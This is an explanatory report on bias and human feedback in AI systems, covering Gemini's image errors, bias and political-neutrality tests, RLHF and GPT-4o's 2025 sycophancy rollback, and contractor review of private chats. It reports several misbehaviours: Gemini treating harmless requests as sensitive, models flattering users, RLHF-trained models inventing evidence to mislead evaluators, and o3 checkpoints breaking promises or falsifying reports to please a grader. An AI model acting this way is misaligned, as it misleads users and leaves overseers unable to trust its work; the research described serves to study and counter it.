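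OpenAI aimed only to match the original data, from which the model had already learned to draw mostly male chief executives. It described the biases in that data as a harder problem and left them for later work. Weighting the remaining images also cannot restore the variety lost when a filter removes pictures. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company addressed the cause in its next model by making the filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

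### Why Gemini drew Black Vikings

In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini the ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

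Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and many were angry that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google paused Gemini's generation of all pictures of people on 22 February.

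Raghavan published his explanation the next day and gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group.

Both causes fit what users saw. But Raghavan did not describe the tuning or the tests before launch, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers never tried historical requests or saw the pictures and let them pass. The first is plausible because a reviewer worried about too little variety will ask for doctors, footballers and dog walkers, which will all look better after the tuning. The new errors appear in requests that nobody had reason to test before the fix, such as one for a medieval pope. OpenAI could have made the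 same mistake if it had checked its filtered model only for explicit images.

Other image generators had a similar weakness. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test of 756 groups of participants in historical events. A language model used Wikipedia to label the races or genders involved. Two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93% correct. The researchers could not test Gemini because Google had turned the feature off. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% for how accurately its pictures included or left out each of seven racial groups, and 56.6% when the researchers asked for people "from diverse racial groups".

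The starting score was low, so the diversity instruction caused only some of the errors. Accuracy rose to 68.6% when a language model first looked up the history and added it to the request, even with the diversity instruction still in place. A system can therefore show varied people for general requests and still depict a particular event accurately, if it checks which kind of request it has received.

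Gemini began generating pictures of people again in late August 2024, using a newer model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying users, starting in English. Google had improved its test sets, written clear product principles, and run red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The app still would not generate images of minors or photorealistic images of identifiable people.

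### Unbiased compared with what?

Reviewers need a standard before they can call a set of pictures biased. They can compare the pictures with the world as it is, with the user's request, or with an ideal such as equal numbers of men and women. Raghavan combined the last two, applying an ideal of variety to open requests and the user's own words to specific ones. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which standard applies to each request.

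A bias review can reach opposite conclusions about the same images depending on the reference it uses. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations. They compared the share of women in the images with both 50% and US employment figures.

| Occupation and version | Women in images | Against 50% | Women in US workforce | Against workforce |
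|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, version 3 Medium | 55% | 5 points above | 74% | 19 points below |
| Pilot, three earlier versions | 12–20% | 30–38 points below | 9% | 3–11 points above |
| Scientist, all four versions | 1–18% | 32–49 points below | 48% | 30–47 points below |

The pictures of scientists fail on both references. But a developer who moved the pictures of teachers and pilots closer to one reference would move them away from the other.

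People who want images to match reality, on the grounds that a picture of a typical workplace should not misrepresent its staff, must choose which workforce to match. Gupta and Brown found that the models underrepresented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points relative to the US workforce. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared five image generators with German employment figures and found no such exaggeration of men's share. In technical jobs, four of the five showed a smaller share of men than Germany employs. The two teams tested different models and jobs, so the choice of country explains only part of the difference. The word "cleaner" is also hard to match to a workforce, since women hold about 29% of US jobs as janitors and building cleaners and 89% of those in housekeeping.

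Those who favour equal numbers are usually less concerned with describing the present. They worry that millions of pictures of male surgeons will teach viewers that the job is for men. Equal numbers are a reasonable aim for a careers brochure but a poor one for a picture of a particular historical event. *Synthetic History* (2025) argues that neither strict historical accuracy nor unrestricted variety is enough by itself for images of the past.

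Since the Gemini episode, researchers have begun to test both whether image generators leave out groups that could appear and whether they add groups that could not. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 prompts, of which 20 leave race and gender open, 20 imply a gender and 20 imply a race. Most generators showed too little variety. Adobe's Firefly showed the most, but also added variety where it did not belong. The best results came from having a language model decide what each prompt left open and rewrite the prompt accordingly. People still had to decide which answers counted as correct, and they left the gender of "housekeeper" open but classed "maid" as female.

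### Panels, test prompts and classifiers

A human panel can notice an offensive or absurd picture that no one had thought to look for, as Gemini's users did. Panels are much worse at judging proportions. In a public vote run by Klassert and colleagues, each participant saw at most four images from each of two models and chose the less biased model. Even a generator that depicts men and women equally often will produce four people of the same gender one time in eight.

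In the English-language votes, people rated Midjourney slightly above DALL-E 3 on bias, although DALL-E 3 came closest to an even split when software classified the faces. Klassert and colleagues treat this as a conflict between human preference and statistics, but the evidence is thin. The gap in the ratings implies that Midjourney would win about 51 of 100 contests, and there were only 251 English contests among all five models. The voters were also judging the images against society's expectations, while the software's results were compared with an even split.

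The choice of raters also affects a bias review. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compares expert raters with people of varied age, gender and ethnicity. The two groups disagreed often about images that showed bias, and less about sexual or violent ones. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Black raters' judgments of bias matched the assessments based on written policy more closely than other raters' did. If a company averages the ratings of a panel with few Black members, it may lose the judgments it most needs. That loss may also affect later models, because developers use ratings to train them.

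Fixed test prompts make results comparable between models and over time, but small changes in wording can greatly change the results. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with two commercial models available in January 2026. With OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, the prompt "a human being" produced men 99% of the time, while "someone" produced women 73% of the time. A reviewer who had tried only one of these prompts would have reported a strong bias in one direction and missed the other. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women in 94% of its pictures. About 96% of the people from both models looked white, so two years after the Gemini pause, a plain request for a person still produced very little racial variety.

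Software made these counts possible, since it can classify thousands of faces in the time a panel needs for a few dozen, but people still have to check its labels. *Newer Is Not Fairer* had one of its two authors check the software's gender labels on 50 images. The author agreed with 48, so the true error rate could still be above 10%. An error rate that high would not overturn a finding that 76% of the images show men, but it could change the conclusion about an occupation where the share is near 50%. Such software also assigns everyone to one of two genders and a handful of races based on appearance.

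### Tests of political even-handedness

Measuring bias in language models also requires a baseline, and political opinions have no equivalent of employment figures. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several legitimate views exist, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had another model grade the answers.

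The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. The example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of those could show bias.

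Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as equal treatment of opposite requests. A tester might ask for one essay defending a Democratic health policy and another defending the Republican one, then compare their depth, evidence and caveats. Across 1,350 such pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with their standing instructions, which include a request to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so the conditions were not quite equal.

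A model can pass this test and still have political opinions. It may write equally good essays for both parties but answer like a Democrat when asked for its own view. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to 46 survey questions with those of American voters, and every model it covers falls on the Democratic side. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that such a lean is unavoidable in models trained to follow human values, although it concedes that many studies of the subject use poor methods, especially multiple-choice questionnaires. Even if a lean in opinions is unavoidable, the range from 66% to 97% suggests that developers have considerable influence over how fairly a model treats opposing requests.

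Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford experiment in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. Prompting could make many of the models answer more neutrally, and more users trusted those answers.

Agreement on individual answers is harder to reach. Anthropic found that two human graders agreed on 85% of pairs in a similar exercise, while its own grading model agreed with GPT-5 on 92%. This shows that the models are consistent with each other, but they could be making the same mistakes. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test about international conflicts, compares model graders with people directly, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers reached 0.75 with each other, and the better model grader reached 0.50 with them. The researchers had picked half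 of the pairs for strong disagreement. On the other half, which they chose at random, the model reached 0.69 and the two people 0.81. A developer could reasonably let a model grade the ordinary cases and send the contested ones to people with different politics.

The US government has also set a definition for the language models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order by President Trump, requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Its main example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Google would agree that such pictures were wrong, but its approach differs from the order's on requests that don't specify race or sex. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideology that distorts AI, and counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as part of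 it, which could cover Google's wish to show a range of football players. The order leaves room for such choices if the vendor discloses them, and it applies only to federal purchases.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to add the two principles to their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report outputs that violate them. They may also ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts. The memo covers image generators only "where practicable", although the order's main example is about images. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued its own guidance to procurement staff.

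Both companies' tests deal mainly with American politics in English. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but they may not appear equally often. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's scoring rules to answers in several languages and finds that a model's neutrality changes with the language of the question.

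## Human ratings in training, and the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025

Developers can use human ratings to train a model as well as to evaluate it, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training rewards for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

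### From comparisons to a reward

The developer takes a model that can already answer requests and has it write two or more answers to each of many requests. Annotators then choose the answers they prefer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can usually judge an answer faster and more easily than they can write an ideal one.

Training takes far more ratings than annotators could give, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

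Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

The predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if A's is higher by 2. During training, the program finds the rewards that best explain the annotators' choices. For example, if 55 of 100 annotators prefer A, its reward should be higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

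Human ratings can teach a model qualities that nobody knows how to write down as rules. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but no one has written a definition of tact that a program could use to check a condolence letter. A developer could instruct the model to "be supportive", but annotators' choices show how much support suits a particular request and when it becomes cloying.

The same process can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users when the facts or their own interests call for something else. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds, which is false. Answer A agrees and answer B corrects the mistake, and 55% of annotators prefer A because it is friendlier. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how training acts on such a small bias. Developers usually maximise the reward minus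 a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

In this example, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by (55/45)^β. If the original model agreed with the false claim 20% of the time, the trained model will agree 23% of the time at β = 1, 41% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10. At β = 10, then, a slight majority among annotators produces a model that usually agrees with the claim. If the same majority had preferred the correction, the rate at β = 10 would have dropped to 3%.

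These values of β are illustrative, and real training only approximates the ideal solution. Training can also amplify sycophancy only if the model already sometimes agrees with the false claim. But in their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

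### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April 2025, while the company was still working on fixes, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May with the technical detail.

OpenAI wanted GPT-4o's default personality to feel more intuitive. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory, and fresher data. During training, OpenAI combines many reward signals, for example for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Paid annotators supply some of the ratings, and contractors also score real chats. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes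 together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can change which answer wins. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than a flattering answer, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%, the correction wins by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. At a weight of 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

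Before the release, results from the automated tests of skills and behaviour were generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it.

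Expert testers spend considerable time talking to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague doubts against good test results, and it released the update because the trial users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

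The user trial was a weak check on this update because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. People who like agreement will click thumbs-up on agreeable answers, whether their ratings are used for training or for a trial. The expert testers applied a different standard, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, so their doubts deserved more weight than the trial's good results. Still, the decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Testers may have had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happened.

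OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

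OpenAI then changed its release checks. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when nobody can measure them precisely and user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would offer some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In April, it had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses.

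It is still uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without that signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

### Approval without accuracy

Users might notice flattery but are less likely to notice a wrong answer that looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such answers more common. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

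In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgments.

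The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because their evaluators also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

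| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed raters | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52%. On question answering, when the reward came from raters with no time limit, the evaluators' judgments after training were wrong more than half the time.

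The evaluators were just as careful with the trained models' output. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

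Wen and colleagues also trained a model with the true results as its reward. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the approximate rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment used models that were small even for 2024, and it gave raters a hard task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so nobody could check an argument against the whole text in three minutes. But commercial raters also work quickly, and the researchers note that anonymous users may spend only about a minute on a judgment.

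### How strongly people reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) directly measured raters' bias toward agreeable answers in three public collections of human comparisons. In a collection that Anthropic made with crowdworkers, people preferred the more agreeable answer 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

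Ties were the most common outcome in all three collections. Among the pairs that differed, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the antibiotics example. But much of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The collections contain different requests, so the choice of raters and instructions may explain only part of this gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three collections to compare their effects.

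Users can also penalise a model for being accurate, so a company that chooses between versions by user satisfaction may reject the most accurate one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to change its answer, its accuracy was 81.9% with instructions that put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% with instructions that demanded strong agreement. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the quality of their final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

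The two explicitly flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, which suggests that companies have little to gain from adding more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They sent the same messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Participants in their 1,500-person experiment also found a more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

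That experiment also raises doubts about how much harm flattery does. Participants first said which way they were leaning on choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that AI advice would drive such people further apart.

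*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reported more worrying results. The 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In conflicts with other people, flattering advice made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with less flattering AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann also had a group without any AI. The subject probably matters too, because a chatbot can add useful facts to an investment decision but has only one side's account of a quarrel.

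Memory can make a model more sycophantic after training. In 2025 OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. Without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the models, so some developers have almost eliminated this kind of sycophancy, at least on this test.

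### When a model follows its grader

Developers now also train models with automatic graders, which score results such as whether code passes its tests. A model can learn to do what the grader rewards even when the developer wants something else. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader.

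The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on invented documents stating the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

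The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and in 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early version did so in 40% and 24% of runs, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

The team repeated the procedure with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, to rule out a general change in how the model treats authority. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other three, the results changed comparatively little.

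The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The versions studied had no safety training, so the rates do not describe the o3 OpenAI released. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the team did not look for. The grader in the documents was not a person, so the study doesn't show that human ratings have this effect. The results still make human checks harder to interpret, because a model that keeps promises only when it expects a reward for honesty can do well in an honesty test and behave differently elsewhere.

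### Better raters, more time and AI assistance

If raters' mistakes cause these problems, choosing better raters and giving them more time should help in principle, but it may not be enough. In the true-results experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model trained on correct judgments misled people less. However, one of the rewards that made wrong answers more convincing came from raters with no time limit. Those raters had judged arguments written before training, and the model then wrote new ones that exploited whatever the reward model had failed to learn from their judgments.

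Reviewers also miss many errors when they have more time. In the study by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python spent about 50 minutes reviewing each code example. They could run the code and consult manuals, but they still missed many bugs, sometimes because they did not know the programming library. At that pace, 10,000 reviews would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

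In 2024, OpenAI instead gave raters an AI assistant. It used RLHF again to train a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, so that researchers had known errors to look for, and then rated critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. For ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

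The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate sample that wasn't selected this way.

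CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than human reviewers did, including reports of bugs that did not exist. Contractors who used it wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. OpenAI did not test whether a chatbot trained on these assisted ratings would be better, because the experiment was too expensive. Training amplifies consistent biases, and McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could add its own.

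In debate, another form of assistance, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. AI judges given human-like personas were more accurate still, at 78.5% compared with 70.1% for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used ten scientific and technological discoveries, found that debate helped people but not weaker AI judges. These results don't establish whether AI judges can replace human ones in general.

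An AI judge that replaces human raters still needs someone to write its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small Llama model separately on rules for 20 such values and on rules for their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rules for the values and 36.9% with the rules for their opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and 20 randomly chosen ones gave mixed results, so the experiment shows a risk but doesn't measure how common it is.

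Assistance may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate can supply better training rewards when the judge is weaker than the model it scores. It cites earlier experiments with four oversight games. Debate did best when the gap in ability between overseer and model was fixed, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger.

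## Contractors who read private chats and watch private footage

People who rate a chatbot's replies usually have to read what users wrote, which many users don't expect. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a report for 404 Media, Cox (2026) used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Someone who worked with the prompts doubted that users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

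Contractors for Meta have described reading similarly personal chats. Others, who labelled footage from its smart glasses, saw people undressing and having sex. These reviews may well improve the products, but they also expose people's private lives to strangers.

### What the Project Lily reviewers see

The reviewers mostly judge tone. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), they check whether ChatGPT answered the request and look for condescension, emojis, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy. The guidelines also forbid the chatbot to pose as a human, so it may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like". Reviewers flag only obvious factual errors, and separate safety teams look for threats of harm or self-harm. OpenAI has good reason to want these reviews, because its release tests missed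 GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025, and lawsuits blame that model for several suicides.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that the company may use chats from personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts to improve its models unless users opt out. By default, it does not use temporary chats or chats from business and education accounts. Other users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls in Settings. Opting out applies only to new conversations, and people who use ChatGPT without signing in have to opt out in each browser. Voice mode has a separate control.

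If a user who has opted out of training rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on the last reply in a long conversation about a divorce may therefore let OpenAI train on all of it. OpenAI doesn't say explicitly whether reviewers may read the conversation too, but it treats their work as part of improving its models, so they probably can.

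OpenAI says a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information from chats before reviewers see them. OpenAI has released a version of this model, which masks eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. On a standard test whose labels OpenAI had corrected, the filter found 98.08% of the personal details, and 96.79% of what it masked was private. If the filter has a 1.92% chance of missing each detail, independently of the others, at least one will remain in about 9% of chats that contain five.

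Real conversations may be harder than the test. On one specialised task, the filter scored 54% on a measure that combines these two percentages, then 96% after further training on similar text. OpenAI uses a version adapted to its own work, so the filter probably scores higher than 54% on Project Lily. But the company warns that the model is not an anonymisation tool and can miss unusual identifiers, especially in short texts.

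Much of what makes a chat private also falls outside the eight categories. If the only midwife on a small island writes about her own miscarriage, her message may contain no name, number or address, yet many of her neighbours would know who wrote it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers don't see usernames, but can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. It sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. OpenAI builds these memories from many conversations, so the summary can combine a job mentioned in March with an illness mentioned in June. The summary is useful to reviewers because they can't judge a personalised reply properly without knowing what information the model had. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user makes models more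 likely to agree inappropriately.

### OpenAI's reply

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reports that the company didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after the story appeared. On its page about data in consumer services, OpenAI states that a "limited number" of authorised staff and outside service providers may access users' content to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. OpenAI logs every access and asks people not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used".

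OpenAI discloses the practice, but its *How your data is used to improve model performance* did not mention human readers in August 2026, a month before the report. A user worried about training would probably have looked there first. The phrase "limited number" also hardly fits hundreds of contractors.

Deleting a chat may not keep reviewers from reading it. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. A redacted copy prepared for reviewers could fall under this exception.

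Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI that September. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about privacy and let outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. The number is plausible, since 300 contractors each reading 60 chats a day would read 4.5 million in 250 working days.

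### Meta's chatbots and smart glasses

*Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four contractors whom Meta had hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier. They described seeing personal details that nobody had removed, including real names, phone numbers and email addresses that users had given the chatbots. Some users treated a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and sent it selfies or explicit photos. Four interviews are too few to show how often this happened across Meta, but the contractors said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in those of other technology companies.

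Meta told Fortune that it limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle any they do see. It said contractors on personalisation projects may access certain personal information under its published privacy policies. A company cannot easily hide a user's details from someone whose job is to judge how well a reply suits that user, and OpenAI faces the same difficulty with memory summaries.

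Contractors' access to private data was a problem for technology companies before chatbots. In 2019, newspapers reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from its voice assistant Siri, and that thousands of people transcribed clips from Amazon's Alexa. Facebook was paying contractors to transcribe audio chats. It said the users had opted in, but it paused the work.

Smart glasses can also record people who never chose to use the product. Meta sold more than seven million pairs of its Ray-Ban glasses in 2025. It contracted Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, to label footage to train its AI to interpret what the cameras record. In February 2026, Sama workers told the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten that they had seen footage of people having sex, using the toilet, undressing and handling bank details. Bystanders can tell from a small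 light on the frame that the camera is on, but not that someone in another country may watch the recording.

The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that nobody had anonymised the footage before the review, while Meta says it filters such data to help remove identifying information. Both accounts could describe the same filter, since the audit of CommonPool found that even a good filter leaves many faces visible in a large collection.

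Less than two months after the Swedish reports, Meta ended the contract. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards but did not say which ones. Sama replied that it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, called the decision retaliation against workers who had spoken out. The timing makes this allegation reasonable but doesn't prove it, and Meta has not responded to it.

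Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta in early March, asking how it processes, stores and reviews data from the glasses. Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation into whether the collection complies with Kenyan law.

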